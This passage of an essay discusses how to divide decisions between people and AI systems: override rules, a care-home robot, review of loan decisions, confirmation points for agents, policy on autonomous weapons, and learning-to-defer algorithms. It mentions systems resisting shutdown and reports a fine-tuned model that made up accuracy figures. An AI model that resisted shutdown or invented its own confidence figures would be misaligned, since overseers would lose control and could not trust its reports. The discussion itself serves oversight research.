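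The same foot movement can therefore be a command on the road and an error in a parking space. Both rules are compatible with human priority if a command means what the driver is trying to do, since someone who hits the wrong pedal wants the car to stop. But the car can only estimate what the driver intends, and a system that acts freely on such estimates will end up overruling people for their own good. Holding back a command is easiest to defend when a slip is likely, a collision could be imminent, and a delay would do little harm.

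Most bad overrides are errors of judgement rather than slips of this kind. A screen that shows whose loan is about to change can save a loan officer who clicks on the wrong file. But if the officer misjudges the right file, the software cannot distinguish the mistake from a good override, because the officer disagrees with the score in both cases. Blocking every decision that contradicts the score would abolish overriding. It is better to let a reversible decision take effect, record it, and have a colleague review it later. If the decision is irreversible, the colleague must review it before it takes effect. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the robot guidelines, told 刘 that software can sometimes roll back a misjudgement, while a robot's may become an irreversible physical act.

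Malicious commands are harder to handle because they can be fully conscious. A driver who deliberately accelerates toward a pedestrian passes the braking rule's test. Sterz and colleagues would say that such a driver lacks fitting intentions, but a system can rarely detect intentions. It can more easily predict what a command would do, and the Chinese texts set limits of this sort. The 2021 norms forbid using AI for unlawful activities, and their Article 7 forbids those who manage AI from using their power to infringe other people's rights. The robot guidelines rule out harm to human life.

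A designer can meet human priority requirements by making some commands easier to give than others. Many people might be allowed to stop a robot, while only a few could raise its speed or grip force, and nobody could order it to push a person. The robot would then refuse some orders, which seems to break the rule that human commands take priority. Distinguishing between refusing to act and refusing to stop mostly resolves this conflict. Under the Declaration, no system should be able to resist shutdown, and a robot that refuses to push someone can still obey an order to switch off. One exception is a robot that drops its load when halted, which should not be halted while it is lifting a patient.

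### Which human, on what, within what limits

All of this assumes that one person gives the command. In a hypothetical care home, a robot helps residents out of bed. At five in the morning, a resident asks to get up, but the home has set the robot to refuse lifts at night unless a nurse is present, because of the risk of falls. The resident's roommate, who never agreed to have a robot in the room, wants its camera off. Under a rule that "the human decides", what the robot should do depends on whether "the human" means the user (the resident), the operator (the home) or the affected person (the roommate).

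The texts do not agree on who the human is either.

| Text | Who decides | On what | A limit on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 norms (CSET) | People in general | Whether to accept an AI service, leave it or halt it | No unlawful use |
| Robot guidelines (Global Times) | People in general | A robot's decisions and actions | No harm to human life |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Human operators | Shutting down powerful systems | Legal liability for harm |
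| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | The public, through democratic support | AI's role in transforming work and society | No irreversible loss of people's future options |
| Burnham's call (Prime Minister's Office) | Elected governments | The future of AI | They must serve the public |
| UN Regulation No. 152 (UNECE) | The driver | Emergency braking | The action must be conscious |

Political leaders also differ on how humans should control AI, even when they agree that a human should be in charge. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, backed by international agreement, while Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In a supplement to the Declaration, the technology institute of the US labour federation AFL-CIO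 adds that workers must help to shape when and how employers introduce AI. In the care home, that would give the nurses a say before the robot arrived. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled on the Declaration's principles agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but agreement is probably easier to get when nobody has to specify which person would be in control.

A usable rule for the care home would give different people the final say on different matters. Being lifted concerns the resident's own body, so the resident can refuse or stop a lift, and the robot obeys as soon as it can set the resident down safely. This is consistent with the 2021 norms, under which users of AI should respect other people's right not to use it. Asking for a lift is different because the home is responsible for the robot and a fall could be serious. The home may keep its night rule, but the robot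 should call a nurse instead of refusing, so that a person considers the request while the resident still wants to get up. The roommate has no say over the lift but can insist that the robot does not record the roommate's half of the room, in line with the guidelines' principle of minimal data collection. If the robot cannot lift safely without a view of that half, the nurse on duty decides, and the home has to give the nurse that authority before the robot's first night.

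## Sorting decisions by how much human involvement they need

Designers can divide decisions between people and the system by sorting everything the system does into four groups, much as the care-home rule divides decisions among people. They should sort individual decisions rather than whole systems, because the same lending software may make some decisions that nobody needs to check and others that it should never make alone.

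| Group | What the system may do | What happens if nobody acts | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved to people | Gather information | Nothing | Reporting an applicant to the police for fraud |
| Waiting for approval | Propose a decision | The proposal waits | Refusing an application when the score is uncertain |
| Open to veto | Decide, with a delay in which someone can object | The decision takes effect | Refusing an application when the score is clear-cut |
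| Automatic | Decide and act at once | The decision has already taken effect | Asking an applicant for a missing payslip |

A human is in the loop when a decision waits for their approval, and on the loop when they can veto it. When decisions are automatic, people are only in command, though they can check samples afterwards. An officer approving a refusal starts from the system's answer, but for a decision reserved for people, such as whether to report a fraud, the officer starts from the evidence.

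### Five questions

Sorting decisions starts with listing them, because a label such as "loan scoring" may hide that the software also lowers existing customers' credit limits. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the basic task for a provider of agents is to make a complete inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. Such an inventory is a good starting point for simpler systems too. The designer can then ask five questions about each entry.

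1. How bad would a wrong decision be for the person it affects? A needless request for a payslip is a nuisance, while a wrong refusal can cost someone a home.

2. Can anyone undo it in time? A lender can withdraw a refusal in minutes, but that does not help an applicant who has already lost the flat. Decisions that are both severe and hard to undo start in the reserved group or the approval group.

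3. How long can the decision wait? If delay does more harm than an occasional mistake, as with emergency braking, the decision has to be open to veto or automatic. A veto needs enough time for someone to notice the decision, understand it and object. If there is less time than that, the decision is automatic whatever the manual calls it, and people have to set its limits beforehand.

4. Does a person know something the system does not? An officer who can phone the applicant brings new information, but one who sees only the score can do little more than guess again. For a mild decision, the approval step is then not worth having. For a severe one, the lender should give the officer more to go on, and if that is impossible, ask whether to use the system for this decision at all.

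5. How many such decisions are there? The designer multiplies the number of cases by the minutes a proper check takes and compares the result with the staff hours available. If it does not fit, the lender can hire people, slow down or send fewer cases to officers. Cutting the minutes per case keeps the signatures but loses the checking.

Volume comes last because a lender that starts from its staffing budget will probably judge most of its decisions harmless enough to automate, whether or not they are.

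### What review gains the lender

Suppose a lender's system scores 10,000 loan applications a week and gets 500 (5%) of them wrong. The lender could have officers approve every decision, or only the 2,000 the system is least certain about.

| | No review | All 10,000 cases | The 2,000 least certain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | None | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Officers' time per week | None | About 420 hours | About 333 hours |
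| Errors that remain | 500 | 495 | 360 |

Reviewing every decision barely reduces the number of errors. Officers catch 20% of the 500 errors, which removes 100, but they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 95. The lender pays for 420 hours of work, or more than ten full-time officers, and ends the week with five fewer errors.

The second plan takes less time and removes 140 of the 500 errors. The 2,000 uncertain cases contain 300 of those errors, an error rate of 15%. After reviewers spend ten minutes on each case, the rate falls to 8%, or 160 errors. The 8,000 unreviewed cases still contain the other 200 errors, so 360 remain in total.

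This result depends on three assumptions, and the most fragile is how well officers do when they check everything. If *c* is the share of errors they catch and *w* is the share of right decisions they wrongly overturn, full review removes a net 500*c* − 9,500*w* errors. There are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so full review reduces errors only if *c* is more than 19 times *w*. With *w* at 1%, the lender is barely past that point. But if officers caught 47% of errors in their 2.5 minutes, full review would match the selective plan, and above 47% it would do better.

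The second assumption is that the system's errors are concentrated in the cases it is uncertain about. If the 2,000 cases were chosen at random, they would contain only 100 errors. If 8% of the reviewed cases still ended up wrong, the total would be 560 errors, which is worse than no review. Officers would probably do better on an ordinary mix of cases, but their error rate would have to be below 5% to help at all. The selective plan therefore depends on how well the rule for choosing uncertain cases finds the errors.

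The third is the 8%, which is plausible only if the officers learn something in their ten minutes. If they see only the score, the share of wrong decisions might stay at 15%.

The calculation also weights all errors equally, although a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mostly hurts the lender. The 200 errors in the unreviewed cases are a particular problem, because the system is confident about them and no officer checks them. The lender could spend another 33 hours a week reviewing a random sample of 200 unreviewed cases and still use less time than full review. It would also have to meet the GDPR's conditions for solely automated decisions for each refusal among the 8,000 cases that no officer examined, so the plan with the fewest errors may not be the easiest to defend in court.

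### Agents and their many small steps

Agents are harder to sort than scoring systems because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and instead recommends confirmation points at significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

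In the May 2026 edition, IMDA gives permanent deletion of data, outgoing messages and payments as examples of irreversible actions. It adds two further reasons to stop and ask, which are unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set, such as a maximum price. If the supervisor is unreachable or no policy covers what the agent is trying to do, IMDA advises denying the action by default. Without that rule, actions that should wait for approval would go ahead automatically whenever staff are busy.

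Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, used a procedure close to the one above. It scored each type of internal IT request on its severity, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

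Dayos treats everything in its automatic tier as fully reversible, but I would object to a designer copying this classification because the tier includes access requests. An employer can revoke access it granted by mistake, but it cannot make someone forget the files they read. The case study reports lower licence costs but doesn't report error rates, so it is evidence that a company can sort its decisions this way, not that Dayos sorted them correctly.

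Decisions can also move between groups. In CodeBuddy, the coding assistant of the Chinese company Tencent, an engineer's approval for editing files lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command, so the command then runs automatically. Tencent monitors approved commands and asks again when one looks suspicious. Approvals that expire would be a simpler safeguard, but they would mean more requests and more tired approvers.

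Sorting actions one at a time, even when done well, can miss harm that builds up across many of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each meeting the agent declines looks justified, since the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week the refusals fall mainly on students, because their requests tend to come at short notice, and the research leader cares strongly about supervising students. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse.

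Baum and colleagues propose oversight before the agent acts. The person who delegates the work writes what they call a normative agenda, which states the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, a research leader might forbid the agent to decline any request for supervision, and tell it to check with her once it has turned down other requests from three people in the same group in a week.

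This fits the four groups fairly well. The boundaries define what the agent may not do, the triggers determine what must wait for a person, and most of the rest can run automatically. A designer can also set limits on totals as well as on single actions, such as how much an agent may spend in a day.

This approach has two difficulties. First, the agent has to follow the agenda. Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda that no mechanism can enforce is just a statement of intent, so they want technical limits outside the model as well as training. Second, the agenda is never complete, so much depends on the inspection afterwards, and a research leader who stops reading the logs no longer oversees much. The argument is philosophical, uses an invented example, and leaves open how well people write such agendas in practice.

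### Forbidding autonomous decisions: weapons

Some proposals would put a class of decisions off limits to AI by law or policy. How much this protects people depends partly on who can lift the ban. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer grant waivers even for prohibited uses, within the law and government-wide policy.

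Weapons are hard to sort because the answers to the five questions conflict. Killing the wrong person is a severe and irreversible mistake, which is a reason to leave the decision to people, but an incoming missile may have to be intercepted automatically because it leaves only seconds to respond.

There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US military's definition, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quotes from a 2012 directive, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) equates the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category with having a human in the loop, and its "operator-supervised" category with having a human on the loop.

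Critics of autonomous weapons often say they want to keep "meaningful human control". Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account that sets two conditions for it. The system must track the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A munition that attacks any vehicle with a certain heat signature fails the tracking condition if it strikes even after the crew climbs out with raised hands, because their surrender ought to stop a soldier but does not change what the munition does.

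On this account, having a person press the final button is neither enough for control nor always necessary. An officer with three seconds to decide and no independent information has very little control. Sky News Arabia makes the same point about an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that people must take part in military decisions involving AI. The US Treasury secretary announced the understanding without a written text, a definition of the decisions it covers or a way to verify compliance.

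US policy uses a different phrase. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person must approve each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguity. Even the department describes the policy inconsistently. An official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive also covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

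According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 wording may change and anyone relying on it should check that it is still current. The same memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that US forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off a system mid-operation, but it also removes one party that might have stopped a faulty system.

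Congress may adopt firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require operator supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a clear example of a decision reserved for humans. It would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, though a system that picks the targets shapes the decision to launch. Liang thought the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

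Written rules do not guarantee much. The US Government Accountability Office asked officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage.

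There is no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on them, but left open whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called this a missed opportunity. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

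The main argument against a ban is speed. A defence that waits for human approval may come too late, and a state that accepts limits fears losing to one that does not. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any discussion of policy has to include what adversaries are doing. The argument from speed is convincing for shooting down a missile but weaker for attacks on people, where the attacker often chooses to hurry. Speed can also make a human decision meaningless. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that systems that leave the final decision to a person can still vastly increase the number of targets and cut the time for each to minutes or seconds.

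A person's approval adds little if that person knows only what the system knows. NOTUS writes that in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever part AI played, an officer who checked the target against the same label would have approved the strike.

The argument from responsibility favors human involvement, because a machine cannot answer for a death and so a person must. The Pentagon replies that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. That is fair only if they had real control. Otherwise the operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Baum and colleagues would place the duty to answer on whoever set the terms of the delegation, regardless of fault,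 because that person had the chance to take precautions. For a weapon, this suggests that the commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target should answer, rather than the soldier at the screen.

So the argument from responsibility does not by itself require a human to fire every shot. But some opponents also object on grounds of conscience, and better accountability cannot answer that objection. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand says that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". If she is right, using an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Test results are therefore unlikely to settle the debate, because they could only persuade people whose objection is that the weapons are unreliable. Neither objection assumes that human judgment is infallible. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment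 despite its fallibility, starting from a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan.

The ICRC's position seems to me the most workable because it sorts weapons instead of treating them all alike. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the others. A ship's missile defence could then act by itself within limits a commander sets, and an operator could halt it. An attack on people would require a decision by someone with time and independent information. The ban on unpredictable weapons is the easiest part to defend, since a commander cannot set sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

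## Algorithms that pass cases to a person

The lender's plan to have officers review only the 2,000 least certain applications depends on software that can find those applications. Passing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and let the machine give no answer, for a fixed penalty, instead of guessing. Engineers call this the reject option.

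### The threshold for handing over a case

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a choice between two answers. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, declining to decide carries a loss of *c*, and *p* is the probability that an applicant will repay. The system approves if *p* is above 1 − *c*, refuses if *p* is below *c*, and declines to decide in between. If *c* is 0.2, it decides only when one answer is more than 80% likely.

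A lender still has to decide the cases that its system declines, and the officer who takes them over can be wrong too. Let *q* be the system's chance of error on a case, *b* the officer's chance of error on the same case, *R* the cost of a review and *E* the cost of a wrong decision. If the system decides, the expected cost is *qE*. If it defers, the lender pays *R* for the review and can expect to lose a further *bE* through the officer's mistakes. Deferring is cheaper when

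*qE* > *R* + *bE*, or, dividing by *E*, when *q* > *b* + *R*/*E*.

The system should defer to a person when its chance of error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same rule for AI agents and points out that it differs from deferring wherever the model is most uncertain.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review costs the lender 10 euros, a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros, and officers get 8% of the cases they review wrong. The threshold is then 8% + 10/2,000, or 8.5%. An application on which the system has a 12% chance of error costs 240 euros on average if the system decides it and 170 euros if an officer does, so it should go to the officer. At a 6% chance of error, the system's decision costs only 120 euros on average, so the system should decide. Reviewing the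 2,000 least certain cases prevents 140 errors, worth 280,000 euros, for 20,000 euros of officers' time. But the system's 15% error rate on those cases is an average, and some of them may be below 8.5%. The lender would do better to review only the cases above the threshold, and all of them if it has the staff.

The officers' error rate affects the threshold far more than the cost of a review or the cost of an error. Doubling the cost of a review raises the threshold only to 9%. Doubling the cost of an error lowers it to 8.25%, and no cost, however high, can bring it below 8%, because below that point an officer is more likely than the algorithm to get the case wrong. But if officers get 12% of cases wrong instead of 8%, the threshold rises to 12.5%, so a lender that has never tested its officers cannot set it sensibly.

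The rule also compares a person with the system only on accuracy, and leaves out an applicant's right to human intervention.

### Training on the person's past decisions

Using 8% for every case is crude, because officers may be very good with salaried applicants and poor with self-employed ones. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the designer trains the model on the person's past decisions as well as on the outcomes. The paper's example is a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

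Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the mistakes of the whole arrangement. With the signs arranged so that smaller is better, it is

Loss = Σᵢ [(1 − *d*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ · (*P*ᵢ + γ)].

For each past case *i*, *d*ᵢ is 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it decides. *M*ᵢ measures how far the model's prediction was from the true outcome, *P*ᵢ does the same for the person, and γ is the penalty for asking the person. The loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the person's errors plus γ on the cases it hands over. Madras and colleagues prove that if *P*ᵢ is the same for every case, this reduces to the reject option, which is what the lender's single threshold of 8.5% implements.

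Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the method easier to train. They count outright mistakes, which gives the rule that the system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer, with room to add a cost for asking. Counting mistakes directly is too hard to optimise, so they treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The lender's model would have three outputs: will repay, will default, and pass to an officer. For each past case the loss is

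Loss = −log *g*(right answer) − [person was right] · log *g*(defer),

where *g* is the probability that the model gives to each output, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. So training always rewards the right answer, and rewards deferring only in the kinds of case that the person has handled well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this loss follows the optimal rule.

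A simpler method is to train one model on the outcomes and another to predict whether the person will be right, then pass the case to the person when the second model's confidence is higher. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a model's limited capacity on cases the person would handle anyway. In an image test with 2,000 training examples, their method got 70% of images right and the simpler one got 62%. With the full training set, the difference was about one point, so a lender with plenty of data might reasonably choose the simpler method.

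Getting the training data is harder than choosing the method. Early methods needed a decision from every reviewer on every training case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one reviewer's decision per case and allows for errors with unequal costs, though it was tested on simulated fraud analysts. Missing outcomes are a worse problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a shop only finds out whether a purchase was fraudulent if it let the purchase through. Similarly, a lender can't tell which of its officers' refusals were right. It could collect some of the missing data by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting the losses.

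Handing over the whole decision also discards what the model had worked out. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that asking the person for the information the machine lacks and combining it with the machine's own can be more accurate than letting either decide alone. An officer could phone the applicant about a disputed debt, enter the answer and have the system rescore the file. But if the new score decides the case, the officer is only supplying data and no longer oversees the decision.

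### Language models that hand over

A credit model outputs a probability, but a language model outputs text, so a designer first has to estimate its chance of error. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals. Each model received a case with a hint about accuracy, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate the case to a person.

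The models escalated at very different levels of stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither model size nor model type predicted this threshold. When the prompt described a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating, the right policy was to escalate below 75% accuracy. GPT-5-mini followed this policy in 65% of cases at first, and in 87% once it had both this ratio and more room to reason.

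Fine-tuning, meaning further training on worked examples, did even better. One fine-tuned model chose correctly in every test except one borderline case, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But its accuracy fell to about 84% without the hint, because it made up accuracy figures. The training had taught it the threshold arithmetic, but the designer still has to supply a sound estimate of the chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also count the person's choice as correct by definition. Under that assumption, the lender's threshold would be 0.5% instead of 8.5%, and officers would probably get most of the 10,000 applications.

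*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of error differently. Its system proposes drug combinations for children with epilepsy in Uganda, based on clinic notes. The system revises its written instructions as it works through past cases, and keeps several versions. For a new case, it runs the notes through five of them, giving more weight to versions that did well in validation. Its confidence is higher when more of the weight falls on the same drugs. For the most confident half of cases, the proposal matched the physician's prescription 95% of the time, and the system can leave the other half to a specialist. Matching the physician doesn't prove that the treatment was good, since the system would also get credit for copying a bad habit. The method ranks cases by the model's confidence alone, so it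 is a reject option rather than learning to defer.

Language models can also hand over part of an answer. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) extends the training losses to generated text, so that the model can defer a passage or even a single token (a word or part of one). Deferring single tokens requires an expert who can supply one token at a time, which suits a larger model better than a human officer. For agents, when they defer matters more than how much they defer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferral can help most before the agent commits to an action, and less as side effects accumulate. A person can stop a refusal letter, for example, only if the agent asks before sending it.

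### Advice where people are unsure

A designer can instead leave every decision to a person and limit the system to giving advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this approach in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each made 25 decisions about invented applicants and could earn a bonus for being right. Participants knew the job each person had applied for, and the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Either the job or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

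| Group | Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | The algorithm's best guess, for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Complementary | The best guess for sales and communications applicants, shown for every applicant | 81.6% |
| Triage | As predictive, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | As complementary, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

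The predictive algorithm recommended hiring type E because enough type E engineers were good to raise the average for the whole type. But participants already knew to hire engineers. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of its calculation and advised against type E, which was correct for the candidates participants were unsure about. Participants overrode this advice for engineers, mostly correctly.

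The winning algorithm gave advice on every applicant, although Forbes India describes its recommendations as selective. Only the two triage groups received no advice on some applicants. Withholding advice was associated with better results when the advice was predictive and slightly worse results when it was complementary, though the second difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence for designing advice around people's weaknesses, but weaker evidence for withholding it.

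Real officers would have a harder time than the participants, who had an on-screen chart showing how job and personality type determined who was good. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice got a question about their algorithm wrong. The benefits were clearer among the rest, so a lender that tries this should explain to its officers what the advice is based on.

### When confidence does not match accuracy

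The 8.5% threshold works only if the system accurately estimates its own chance of error. A system is calibrated if about 10% of the cases where it reports a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. If it reports 5% for cases that it gets wrong 10% of the time, those cases stay with the system when they should go to an officer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are.

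The lender can find the problem by grouping past decisions by reported chance of error and comparing that chance with the actual error rate in each group. It should do this separately for each kind of case. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for one set of loan cases and 27 points too high for one set of comments.

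The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on fresh cases, making all its probabilities more or less extreme. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found that this improves calibration but leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Scaling therefore changes how many cases officers see if the lender uses a fixed threshold, but a lender that always reviews the 2,000 least certain cases will still review the same ones. If the system's errors are scattered through the confident cases, the lender needs a better signal of which cases are likely to be wrong.

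*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a probe that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer to a financial question is wrong. When people could review 20% of the answers, the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors in one model, and 12 points more in another, than the models' own estimates did. In a third model, whose outputs were already informative, the probe did no better than a combination of signals from those outputs. An older fix is to set a separate threshold for each type of answer, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) traces to work on badly estimated probabilities. A lender could set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

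### Cases unlike the training data

If the lender starts advertising to self-employed people after training its model on employees, the model may still estimate a low chance of error for them, and a calibration check on last year's applications would look fine. In Uganda, Rajesh and colleagues found that general-purpose language models followed Western prescribing habits that did not fit local practice. Neurologists discovered this by reading the models' reasoning, and examples from 50 local patients were enough to improve the results considerably.

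A change in who is applying is often the first sign that automatic decisions have become less reliable, and checking a random sample of those decisions can confirm it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes automating decisions in each range of scores only while recent random audits support it, and sending all other cases to analysts. Under this approach, a lender would send self-employed applicants to loan officers until enough audited decisions supported automating their cases. Gathering that evidence could be slow, because loans take months or years to go bad.

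A system that learns only from the cases it defers to an expert can't find out whether its other answers were right. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that relies on average accuracy will stop deferring such cases, and no later review can correct the mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models backed by human experts. Instead of the average, its algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy that rises as evidence accumulates, so cases with little evidence behind them tend to go to a person.

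### Reviewers who tire or fall behind

The officers' 8% is not constant either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts to such changes by using the time and the reviewer's recent results to decide whether to defer. In an image-labelling test with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed real reviewers' curves, it was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer.

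Most of that gain came from the regular pattern over time. Without feedback on the reviewer's recent results, the system lost at most 0.36 points. The feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. A lender could probably get much of the benefit from knowing that its officers do worse after three o'clock, without tracking anyone individually. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to monitor workers, and this approach would also avoid that risk.

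I have doubts about applying this to loans. If officers' error rate rises to 12% in the afternoon, an application that the system has a 10% chance of getting wrong goes to an officer in the morning but to the system in the afternoon. Whether the applicant has the protection of human review then depends on the time of day. If the decision can wait overnight, holding it for a rested officer is fairer.

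When reviewers are overloaded, the queue grows or they spend less time on each case. Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the rule by counting the delay to others as part of the cost of deferring a case. If that delay costs 40 euros, the lender's threshold rises from 8.5% to 10.5%. This minimises total cost, but people get the least human attention on the busiest days, and the calculation assumes that experts are always right.

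The training method can also overload reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) found that models trained with standard loss functions defer too much as the pool of reviewers grows. With 20 human annotators, a model trained with one of these functions handed over at least 99% of the images. Estimating each reviewer's accuracy separately avoided this.

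Choosing among reviewers by cost alone creates a similar problem. The general rule in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sends each case to the reviewer with the lowest expected loss plus fee. If a senior underwriter charges the lender 40 euros a case and gets 5% wrong, the average cost including errors is 140 euros, against 170 for an ordinary officer, so every deferred case would go to the senior underwriter. Alves and colleagues avoid this by capping each reviewer's workload and assigning cases within those caps.

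### When the harder cases fall on one group

Deferral can improve average performance while making one group worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this effect in systems that abstain when unsure, and warns that good overall figures can hide it. Mozannar and Sontag found a similar effect when they combined a classifier with a simulated human reviewer. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive or hateful than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the reviewer. When they combined the two by comparing confidences, the gap rose to 0.449, about twice that of the classifier alone.

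At the lender, the group might be young people or recent immigrants with short credit histories. Their applications go to officers more often, so they wait longer even if the decisions are equally good. If the officers are biased against them, the decisions are worse too. To see this, the lender would have to compare each group's error rates, deferral rates and waiting times after the officers have decided.

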